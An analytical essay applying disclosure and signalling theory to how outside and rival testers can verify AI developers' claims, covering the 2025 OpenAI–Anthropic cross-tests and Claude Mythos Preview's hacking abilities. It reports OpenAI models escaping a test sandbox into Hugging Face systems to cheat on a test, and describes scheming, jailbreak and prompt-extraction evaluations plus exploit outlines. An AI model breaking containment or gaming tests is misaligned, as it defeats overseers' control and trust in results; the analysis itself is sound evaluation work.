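The same thing can happen with invitations. Five developers have models with strengths of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each wants the public to think its model is strong. If none of them invites testers, the public assumes each model is average, at 60. The developers at 80 and 100 do better by inviting testers, which leaves three untested models that average 40. The developer at 60 then has a reason to invite testers too, and after that so does the one at 40. Only the developer at 20 doesn't invite testers, and the public can infer that its model is the weakest.

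In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a version of this for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always show all the data, so he never gives a report that makes buyers value the product less than the full data would justify. Buyers therefore never underestimate a product. But buyers who understand his motives are right on average, so they can't overestimate one product without underestimating another. They must therefore estimate every product correctly, which means the salesman has hidden nothing relevant.

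If this held for AI, we could assume that any developer that made a checkable claim but kept testers away had the worst model consistent with that claim. I doubt it holds in many real cases, because it depends on several conditions that often fail.

One condition is that outsiders can easily check the claim. Grossman himself gives a counterexample, a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take four years of medical school to explain. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, but nobody can verify that, partly because it's unclear what "best" means. Nobody can verify a developer's claim of "our safest model yet" either, partly because it's unclear what "safest" means.

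Disclosure also has to take very little effort and carry very little risk. In the example of the five developers, suppose the staff time that testing takes and the risk of leaking secrets are together as bad for each developer as losing 25 points. The developers at 100 and 80 still invite testers. The one at 60 stays silent, because it would end up with 35 if it invited testers and gets 40 by staying silent alongside the two developers with weaker models. A developer that keeps testers away may therefore have a respectable model and a good reason for secrecy.

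The public also has to know that the developer has something to disclose. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding information. If some developers haven't tested, for example, whether their models can help with biological weapons, a developer that ran such a test and disliked the result can keep quiet and be mistaken for one of them.

Finally, everyone must agree on which results are good news for the developer. The apple seller always wants buyers to expect more apples. But an AI developer may want customers to think its model is extremely able and regulators to think it is harmless, and the same hacking test can affect both impressions. When such a developer says nothing about the test, it's hard to know whether to raise or lower one's estimate of the model's hacking ability.

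All this assumes that readers are suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments where a sender could disclose or withhold private information and a receiver had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence did mean bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average.

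People who follow AI news get very little of that feedback because they rarely learn what an unpublished test found. Analysts and rival companies have more reason to notice what is missing, so they may do better than the players in the experiment. But a developer that expects most of the public to overlook its silence is probably right.

### When an exaggerator stays away

We can now work out when a developer that knows it is exaggerating would be afraid to invite testers. Let v be what it gains if the public believes the claim, over and above what it would get by making the claim without testers. Let c be the cost of the invitation, p the chance that testers expose the exaggeration, and L the loss if they do. The exaggerator stays away when

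v(1 − p) < pL + c

which is the same as

p > (v − c) / (v + L)

With v = 100, L = 100 and c = 5, the threshold is 95/200, or 0.475. A developer that is exaggerating won't invite testers if it thinks they have more than a 47.5% chance of catching it.

An honest developer makes the same calculation, but replaces p with the chance that testers wrongly contradict a true claim. With these figures, the invitation distinguishes honest developers from exaggerating ones if testers catch more than 47.5% of exaggerations and wrongly contradict fewer than 47.5% of true claims. Competent testers with decent access should meet both conditions.

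The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the gain from being believed is 300 instead of 100, perhaps because the developer is about to sell shares, the exaggerator will risk inviting testers unless they have at least a 74% chance of catching it. If the loss from being caught is 300 and the gain stays at 100, a chance of about 24% is enough to deter it.

The probability p is also lower in practice than the testers' skill might suggest, because exposure takes several steps. Suppose testers have an 80% chance of discovering the exaggeration, an 80% chance of saying so plainly if they discover it, and a 70% chance of getting their finding published if they say so. Multiplying these gives p = 0.448, which is low enough that the exaggerator still invites testing.

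Testers are less likely to find problems when they have little time or limited access, or when they are asked to rerun the developer's own experiments. Testers who hope for another contract may soften their reports. A developer with the right to approve a report before publication can block it. Developers can also choose testers whose expertise doesn't match the claim being tested, which is harder for outsiders to spot than a veto over publication.

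The wording of the developer's claim also matters. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". This claim is specific enough that a test could show it to be false. Testers can give the model and a group of skilled people the same software and compare what they find.

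A developer that says its model would cause chaos if released runs almost no risk of being contradicted by outside testers, because they can confirm that the model has an ability without learning whether its release would cause harm. Even a developer that privately expected no chaos would therefore happily invite them. Spence made a related point in a footnote, that education might signal one kind of ability and not another.

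False claims of danger are also harder to expose clearly. If testers fail to reproduce a dangerous ability, the developer can say that the testers didn't try hard enough or used the wrong tools, and it may be right. Testers can challenge the claim more effectively when the developer has to give them its method and original results, because they can then look for a mistake or trick instead of just reporting that they failed.

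### How much a confirmation adds

In a hypothetical example, a developer's claim starts at even odds of being true, and truthful developers are twice as likely as exaggerating ones to invite testers. An invitation then raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If testers confirm 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds by 9, to 18 to 1, or about 95%.

On the earlier figures, exaggerators wouldn't invite testers who catch them 90% of the time. But a developer with hardly any reputation to lose might put L at 5 instead of 100. It would then invite the testers, because its expected gain of 10 would exceed its expected loss of 9.5, including the cost of the invitation. Other exaggerators will invite testers because they underestimate the chance of being caught.

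A favourable report is weaker evidence if the developer can ask five testers and publish only one result. The chance that all five catch an exaggeration is 0.9 to the fifth power, about 59%, so an exaggerator gets at least one favourable report 41% of the time. A truthful developer almost always gets one. The published report therefore multiplies the odds that the developer is truthful by only about 2.4, which raises the probability to about 83% instead of 95%.

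Even that is too generous if exaggerators respond to the new rules. An exaggerator that fails with all five testers publishes nothing and so avoids the loss L. With v at 100, five invitations cost it 25 and bring an expected gain of 41, so inviting them is worthwhile. If exaggerators come to invite testers as often as truthful developers do, the invitation is no longer evidence of truthfulness, and a favourable report raises the probability that the developer is truthful from 50% to only 71%.

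The 41% depends on the testers making their mistakes independently. Five testers who all run the same experiments would tend to make the same mistakes, so inviting more testers would be less helpful to a developer who exaggerates. It would also be less helpful to the public, if the public saw all the reports.

Milgrom's paper also shows that if buyers can take in only some of the facts about a product, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact he showed. If the developer has room for only one report and it is favourable, 83% is about right. But if readers know that there were five testers and that the developer could have published all five reports, they should assume that the four missing reports were unfavourable. One confirmation and four contradictions multiply the odds by 9 × (1/9)⁴, or 1/729, which brings the probability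 below 1%.

So the same favourable report could justify 95% confidence or almost none, depending on how many other reports the developer withheld. A developer could clear this up in one sentence by saying how many testers it asked and how many finished. A developer that withheld nothing should want to include that sentence.

### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal in AI. It defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer if it backs down or breaks its word. The brief was written mainly for governments, but one of its case studies covers companies that release language models.

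Their definition requires only that breaking a promise be costly, while Spence's condition requires that the signal cost a bluffer more than an honest sender. An action can meet the first requirement without meeting the second, so both are worth applying to what developers do.

The first kind is tying hands, which means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. A developer ties its hands if it promises to publish its testers' full report on 1 March, whatever it says. Because the promise includes a date, everyone can check on 2 March whether the developer kept it. In the earlier example, a guarantee of publication would raise the probability of the last step from 70% to 100% and the overall chance of exposure from 0.448 to 0.64, which is enough to deter the exaggerator. The promise burdens an honest developer much less, since it expects to like the report. I think this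 kind offers the most deterrence of the four relative to the burden on honest developers.

Sunk costs are incurred at the start. The costs of giving a rival access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025, are mostly of this kind. Each company spends staff time on the arrangement and can't take back whatever the rival learns. But risking secrets is a poor signal of a model's strength, because a developer with a real breakthrough has more secrets to lose than one that is bluffing. Giving a rival access is informative because the rival might discover a bluff and report it.

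Installment costs come due over time. The brief classifies Anthropic's early decision to delay its Claude model as an installment cost, because the company waited until a competitor had released a similarly capable product. A developer loses sales for as long as it withholds a finished model.

Withholding a model supports a developer's claim that it is harmful much better after someone else has confirmed the model's ability. Before then, the developer might be bluffing about ability, and it would lose little by withholding a mediocre model that wouldn't have sold well anyway. Once everyone accepts that the model is able, a developer that is bluffing about harm has to give up a profitable product that it knows to be safe. A developer that truly expects harm gives up the same sales but also avoids lawsuits.

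Reducible costs are those the sender pays at the start but can recover later. The brief's examples include investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret. A developer might similarly build a secure facility where outsiders can examine its models, then use it for its own research. The more of the money the developer expects to recover, the weaker the spending is as a signal. Withholding a model also becomes a reducible cost if the developer later sells a version with stronger safeguards.

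Grossman's paper suggests another approach for cases where buyers can't check quality but can see failure. A lawyer who can't prove his skill can offer to charge $10,000 if he wins and to charge far less, or even pay the client, if he loses. A developer could likewise promise to compensate customers if someone breaks its safeguards within a year, which would be expensive for a developer that knew its safeguards were weak. This promise would work less well than the lawyer's fee because the users of an AI model may be the ones trying to break it, whereas Grossman assumed that customers don't affect the chance of failure. A claim of danger has no obvious equivalent, since a developer that never released a model has no customers to refund if the model turns out to be harmless.

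### Developers who are sincerely wrong

The strongest reason to distrust this scheme is that it assumes the developer knows the truth. Grossman's seller has counted the apples, but a developer that has just trained a new model has run some tests of uncertain quality on something it doesn't fully understand.

Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender has to acquire the information before communicating, which usually takes effort or money, as when doctors diagnose patients. Developers also have to acquire their information, and they choose how hard to look. A developer that looks briefly and finds nothing wrong can honestly say that it knows of no serious danger.

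A sincerely mistaken developer expects testers to agree with it, so it invites them as readily as a developer that is right does. Suppose that half of all false claims are lies and half are honest mistakes, that no liar ever invites testers, and that 80% of sincere developers do, whether or not they are right. An invitation then rules out lying. But 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones come with an invitation, so it is still only twice as likely when the claim is true. If we started from even odds, an invitation would again raise the probability that the claim is true to 67%.

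Some developers invite testers because they don't know how risky their models are and want help finding out. Such an invitation isn't a sign of confidence. It would be a pity if readers punished these developers when testers found a problem, because a developer that expects punishment will learn to invite testers only when it already knows what they'll find.

If liars are too frightened to invite testing, the false claims of developers who do invite it are honest mistakes, and testers can catch these only if they don't make the same mistakes themselves. Testers who design their own experiments might still confirm only 10% of false claims, and their confirmation would raise the probability that a claim is true to 95%, as before. Testers who rerun the developer's experiments are likely to repeat its mistakes. If they confirmed 60% of false claims and 90% of true ones, their agreement would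 raise the probability only from 67% to 75%.

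## What the participation of rival developers shows

A rival developer has staff who build the same kind of system and know how such systems fail. It also competes for the same customers, so it has a reason to look hard for faults and publish them. Government testers and non-profit evaluators may have the skill, but they don't gain customers when a model does badly.

Competitors profit from one another's trouble. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for restricting how the military could use its models, rivals quickly accepted the terms Anthropic had refused, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). A credible report that a developer's model was unsafe, or much weaker than advertised, could also bring its rivals business.

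Suppose, with invented figures, that a friendly tester confirms 96% of true claims and 48% of false ones. Its confirmation doubles the odds that a claim is true, which raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 67%. A hostile rival confirms only 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Its confirmation multiplies the odds by 12, which raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 92%.

A contradiction, however, is stronger evidence when it comes from the friendly tester, and should lower the reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 7%. A contradiction from the hostile rival should lower it only to about 30%, because the rival often contradicts true claims. For either tester, a finding that goes against its bias is stronger evidence than one that fits it.

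Developers sometimes publish results that favour a competitor. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rival's model came first with 92.4%. The ranking is more believable because DeepMind could have designed an exam that its own models would win, but did not.

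### Why a rival may go easy

Many of these rivals also do business with each other. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Google published a damning report on a Claude model, it would lower the value of its own investment.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, also competes with Anthropic. In July 2026 Musk called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" and said nobody had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). His praise seems to be weaker evidence than it would be from someone who was only a competitor, because he also said he would never cut Anthropic off. That suggests Anthropic relies on his companies for something, and suppliers like their customers to do well.

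Fear of retaliation can also keep a tester quiet. Suppose a company finds a serious fault in a rival's model and would gain 10 by publishing it. The rival would then publish harsh reports in every later round of testing, each costing the first company 8. If there is a probability d that each round leads to another, the expected cost of retaliation is

8d / (1 − d)

The company's loss from retaliation exceeds 10 when d is above about 0.56. It therefore publishes in a one-off exchange, but in a permanent arrangement where d is 0.9, it would lose 72 and do better to say nothing. Regular mutual testing gives companies more practice at finding faults, but also more reason to hold back criticism.

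The companies also share some political interests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Dario Amodei argues that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access or update the safeguards. That is true, but both companies make their money from closed models, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. If OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that a Chinese open-weight model was dangerous, its agreement would add little to the evidence.

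The big laboratories don't all support equally strict rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties enforced by the state's attorney general. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. An OpenAI endorsement of compulsory audits would be more surprising, and so more informative, than another warning about open models.

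Rivals can also make the same honest mistake. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon worked at both companies before he resigned in September. People who learned the field in the same few offices may overestimate the same dangers. Rival developers also all benefit if customers believe that AI is extremely powerful. If this shared background and incentive led a rival to confirm 90% of true claims of danger and 40% of false ones, its confirmation would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to only 69%, barely more than the friendly tester's would.

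### The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on models the other was already selling. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI (2025) explained that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model because these would have interfered with the tests. The models kept the refusals they had learned in training, so they were not helpful-only versions. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API, which customers' software uses to send requests.

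OpenAI tested whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them, whether it resists jailbreaks, whether it makes up facts, and whether it schemes, for example by deceiving people to reach a goal. In one test, the operator's instructions contained a password and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's own o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. On scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* put the average scheming rate below 25% across the models.

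The jailbreak test best illustrates how much results depend on the grader. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for instance by translating it or asking about the past instead of the present. An automatic grader scored the answers, and the main measure covered the most harmful 10% of attempts. The two Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's researchers then read many of the supposed failures and concluded that the grader's mistakes caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell them without breaking discrimination law. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria such as income and credit history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI's correction is easy to believe because OpenAI would have looked better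 if it had left the scores alone. But a less scrupulous rival could have made Claude look worse just by not reading the answers.

A rival's tests also reflect its experience with its own products. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations in which human testers had searched for prompts that worked on particular models. The Claude models did very well, even better than o3. OpenAI said it expected this because the prompts targeted its own models. A tester in this position may miss weaknesses that only the other company's models have.

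Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* found no egregiously misaligned model. It rated OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than the Claude models, particularly by cooperating more with harmful requests. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), they were more willing to give detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious, but regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

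So both companies published something that favoured the other. VentureBeat reported that both also found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, harder to jailbreak than ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1. Because the companies used different tests, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

The stakes were fairly low, though, because poor results for an outgoing model don't lose many sales. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, so when the reports came out on August 27, it could say that the new model had improved on several of the faults Anthropic found. Each company also published its findings on its own website, so readers can't independently check whether either left anything out.

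Anthropic and OpenAI had given each other special access with relaxed filters, but Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A developer that tests a rival's models by invitation can lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings.

The results are out of date, since every model in the exercise is now several generations old. It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated it. OpenAI wrote that better shared tools would make "future iterations even easier", so it evidently had more exercises in mind. But in July 2026 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes both companies as well as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, were sharing information about threats but not their unreleased models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says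 frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

Neither company in the 2025 exercise was checking the other's warnings, though people sometimes cite it as proof that rivals can do so. OpenAI said it was exploring what concerning things the models might attempt, not estimating how likely these were in the real world. Anthropic had launched Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that May because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. A rival might have tested that claim about danger, but none of OpenAI's four subjects addressed it. Anthropic's researchers were also modest about their half of the exercise, writing that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

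### Testing, joining, endorsing and matching

News reports often say that a rival has "backed" a developer's claim when the rival has done something much weaker than test it.

A rival developer's test of a model provides evidence only about what it measured. For example, a test of how the model responds to rudeness provides no evidence about hacking.

A rival may instead accept access as a partner, as Google and Microsoft did when they joined Project Glasswing. Their participation shows that they thought the model might help them find flaws in their own software, and that they didn't want to be without it while others had it. But a company decides to join before it has used the model much, if at all. Google and Microsoft would probably have joined even if they thought the model was only half as good as Anthropic claimed, because it would still have been worth trying. Their decision to join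 is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability, and hardly any evidence that a general release would have done serious damage. Their engineers' later findings could be strong evidence of ability, if the companies published them.

It is even easier to endorse a warning, as Musk did in September 2026 when he reposted an essay by Amodei and commented that Amodei was right. He later said that he agreed the risk was serious but didn't agree with all of Amodei's plan for slowing down and regulating AI. He also said that the public should believe people at OpenAI and Anthropic when they call their models extremely dangerous. His comments show what he believes, or wants others to believe. He was relying on those people's statements and on incidents the companies had disclosed, so anyone who already knew about these should not count his opinion as a new measurement of the risk.

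In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a similar case, in which people at rival laboratories signed a letter asking for government-backed rules on slowing down. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. The signatories may well be sincere, but a company that only wanted to stop its competitors from getting ahead would also want rules that bind everyone at once. The letter is therefore better evidence that the signatories are worried than that AI is dangerous.

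A rival can also build a model with the same ability. For claims about ability, this is the best confirmation of the four, since the rival doesn't need the first developer's permission or access to its model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in tests of hacking skill, which made it hard to argue that Anthropic had imagined such an ability. Unreleased models from the two companies also found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, which may be another example if the discoveries were independent.

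When a rival developer matches a model's abilities, more people will soon have them, so defenders have less time to prepare. But if the rival sells its model to the public and nothing terrible happens, the first developer's warning of harm looks less convincing, at least for models with similar safeguards.

### Musk's plan for rivals to test each other

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models did this to cheat on a test. Musk has cited the incident as a reason for developers to stop relying on their own checks.

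In an interview recorded just before the disclosure, he had already suggested an alternative in which leading companies would hold a call about safety every few weeks and give competitors a week or two of early access to new models. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he told *The Economist*, in remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The government would step in only if a company flagged a problem and the developer did nothing about it.

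On September 15, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. The Paper's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that he objected to companies "grading their own homework". He compared a developer to a writer who can no longer see the mistakes in a manuscript, according to Wallstreetcn's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, which published a transcript of the interview. He also worried that developers tune their models to familiar tests, so that a model learns to pass them without becoming safer. Each company would therefore run its own tests on the others' models through an API. He said they could start immediately, without waiting for a new regulator.

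The Paper reported that Amodei had recently called for slower development and third-party evaluation, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had expressed support for stronger safety measures. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said at the same summit that safety was mainly an engineering problem and that slowing the industry was the wrong focus. In these statements, none of the three executives accepted or rejected testing by competitors.

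Musk's comparison with the film industry doesn't quite support his plan. He pointed out that American studios avoided government censorship by setting up their own ratings system. But that system uses a board of parents working for the studios' trade association to rate films, rather than having studios rate each other's.

### Secrets, competition law and unfair grades

Companies would worry first about their secrets. A competitor could use test access for distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of another company's model. Musk replied that the logs would reveal this. He is probably right about crude copying, since a jailbreak test like OpenAI's needs only about 1,200 prompts and collecting training data would usually take far more. But the logs can't show what the testers learned by reading the answers, or whom they told about an unannounced ability.

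Musk is also not the ideal person to offer this reassurance, because he testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models to train its own model, Grok (Awesome Agents Weekly, *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models*). Companies are nervous even about testers that don't compete with them. OpenAI and Anthropic have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they fear for their trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

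Including Chinese companies would be harder. American officials already describe Chinese distillation of American models as theft, and another export order like the one Anthropic received in June would make it illegal to give a Chinese competitor early access.

The companies would also bring very different standards to the job. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded developers on risk assessment, among other things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, xAI got a D−, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai failed. A company that neglects its own tests might still be eager to test a competitor's model, but its approval would offer little reassurance.

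Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar rule. Safety testing isn't such an agreement in itself, but early access would let each company learn how good its rivals' next products are and roughly when they will go on sale, and adjust its own prices and launch dates in response. If four companies then agreed that a fifth should hold back its model, a court would have to decide whether they were acting to protect the public or to protect themselves from competition.

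Rivals could grade too harshly or too leniently. A rival that wanted to delay a launch could count every ambiguous answer as a failure and raise the alarm. Under Musk's July version, an unresolved alarm would bring in the government, which had shown in June that it could take a company's best models off the market. Companies that expect to test each other for years could instead be too lenient, because they have the reasons for politeness described above.

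With more testers, leniency is less likely to hide a real fault, but false alarms are more common. Suppose each of the four other American companies on Musk's list has a 70% chance of keeping quiet about a real fault. If they decide independently, all four will keep quiet 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so at least one will report the fault 76% of the time. But if each company also has an 8% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound model, at least one will do so 28% of the time. Publishing the full conversations would help with both problems because outsiders could check the grades. For tests of weapons or hacking, though, the conversations may be too dangerous to publish.

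### Using rivals' tests without the rivals

Some of these problems disappear if a neutral body does the testing. Axios reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the industry pay for a standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*, and both Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* noted in May that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

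Musk doubts that government officials understand the technology well enough to judge a release. But companies could give a government body their tests, and its staff could run all of them on every new model. Competitors would then contribute their expertise without testing one another's models themselves. This would also avoid a problem with Musk's plan for companies to make their testing tools open source. Developers could tune their models to those tools, as he complains they do now.

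Google DeepMind has been working on a technical version of the same idea. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models. If this works between competitors, one company could run a secret test on another's secret model without either handing over its test or model. Somebody would still have to judge whether Opus 4 gave the landlord a good answer, preferably someone who doesn't work for a company that sells chatbots.

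## Claude Mythos Preview: a confirmed ability and a disputed danger

Between April and November 2026, government testers, academics and the maintainers of widely used software learned a good deal about what Claude Mythos Preview could do, but much less about how much damage it would have done if Anthropic had put it on general sale in April.

### What Anthropic claimed on April 7

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model could work out how to attack many of these flaws, usually with no human help after the first request. The company expected other models to gain the same skills soon, and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

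A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit because other defences block the attack. A model could therefore be very good at finding vulnerabilities but very poor at developing exploits for them.

The public argument about Mythos also mixes up four questions: whether the ability was real, whether earlier models lacked it, whether other developers had it or soon would, and whether releasing the model would have added risk, meaning damage beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. Showing that a cheaper model can find the same flaw helps answer the second and third questions, and perhaps the fourth, but it isn't evidence that Mythos lacked the ability.

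### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 11 partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They and at least 40 other organisations with access could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, to test programs whose source code they didn't have, and to try breaking into their own networks.

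Once Anthropic's $100 million in free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. These prices were five times those of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, by July 6, on the lessons, the flaws fixed and any other improvements it could disclose.

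In October, Anthropic moved the members into a wider programme that gives vetted security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models.

Glasswing was set up to repair software, and it was a poor experiment. Its published terms didn't include running an older model over the same code with the same budget, the obvious way to learn how much of the result was due to Mythos.

### Thousands of flaws and 198 human checks

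*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff ran their own search for security flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where the mistakes were, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then filtered out the trivial findings.

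A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found the 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The flaw is in the code that handles acknowledgements, the messages that tell a computer which of its data has arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of the acknowledged range made sense but didn't check the start. An attacker could choose a start about two billion places away from the real data, which made the arithmetic overflow and let one number pass checks for being both below one limit and above a higher one. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

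The flaw in the FreeBSD operating system was more dangerous. For 17 years, a mistake in its file-sharing service could have let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server. Mythos Preview found the mistake and wrote the whole attack. The attack was too long for the available space, so the model split it across six messages.

After several thousand scans of Linux, the model couldn't exploit any of the flaws that an attacker could reach remotely, though it did chain several flaws together to give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Anthropic's staff thought the FFmpeg flaw, which featured prominently in the announcement, would be hard to turn into a working attack.

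The claim of "thousands" rests partly on extrapolation. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. By April 7 they had reviewed 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the rest were similar, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. They said they could not be certain of this, a caution missing from the main announcement.

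If the 198 were a random sample, the true rate of exact agreement would probably be between 84% and 93%, which is high enough to support a claim about thousands. But Anthropic sent its reviewers the most serious-looking bugs first, and those may be the easiest to rate. The reviewers were also working for Anthropic. A maintainer deciding whether to fix a flaw is a more demanding judge, and maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. For the unfixed ones, Anthropic published hash commitments, short codes that would let readers check its documents later.

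Its evidence on exploits needed less extrapolation. The staff had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to write attacks using flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws, so the experiment measured skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

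All of this was still Anthropic's account of its own model. The patched flaws were the main part that outsiders could check for themselves.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from two kinds of test. In the first, capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

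Each of these exercises tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to move from one computer to the next, often for days. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all attempts, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Performance was still improving when Mythos Preview reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

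The simulated company had nobody defending it. Real networks often have staff and software watching for intruders, and an attacker who is noticed can be shut out. In AISI's simulation, the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

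If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack, a model that would otherwise always succeed would succeed only 19% of the time (0.95³²). A model that would otherwise succeed in 3 of 10 attempts would succeed about 6% of the time, or about 16% if the chance of an alarm at each step were 2%.

These numbers are invented, and they could underestimate the model. It had no reason to avoid detection in AISI's simulation, and might be stealthier if detection had consequences. Even a 6% success rate wouldn't be very comforting, because an attacker who tried 100 such companies would expect to get into about six.

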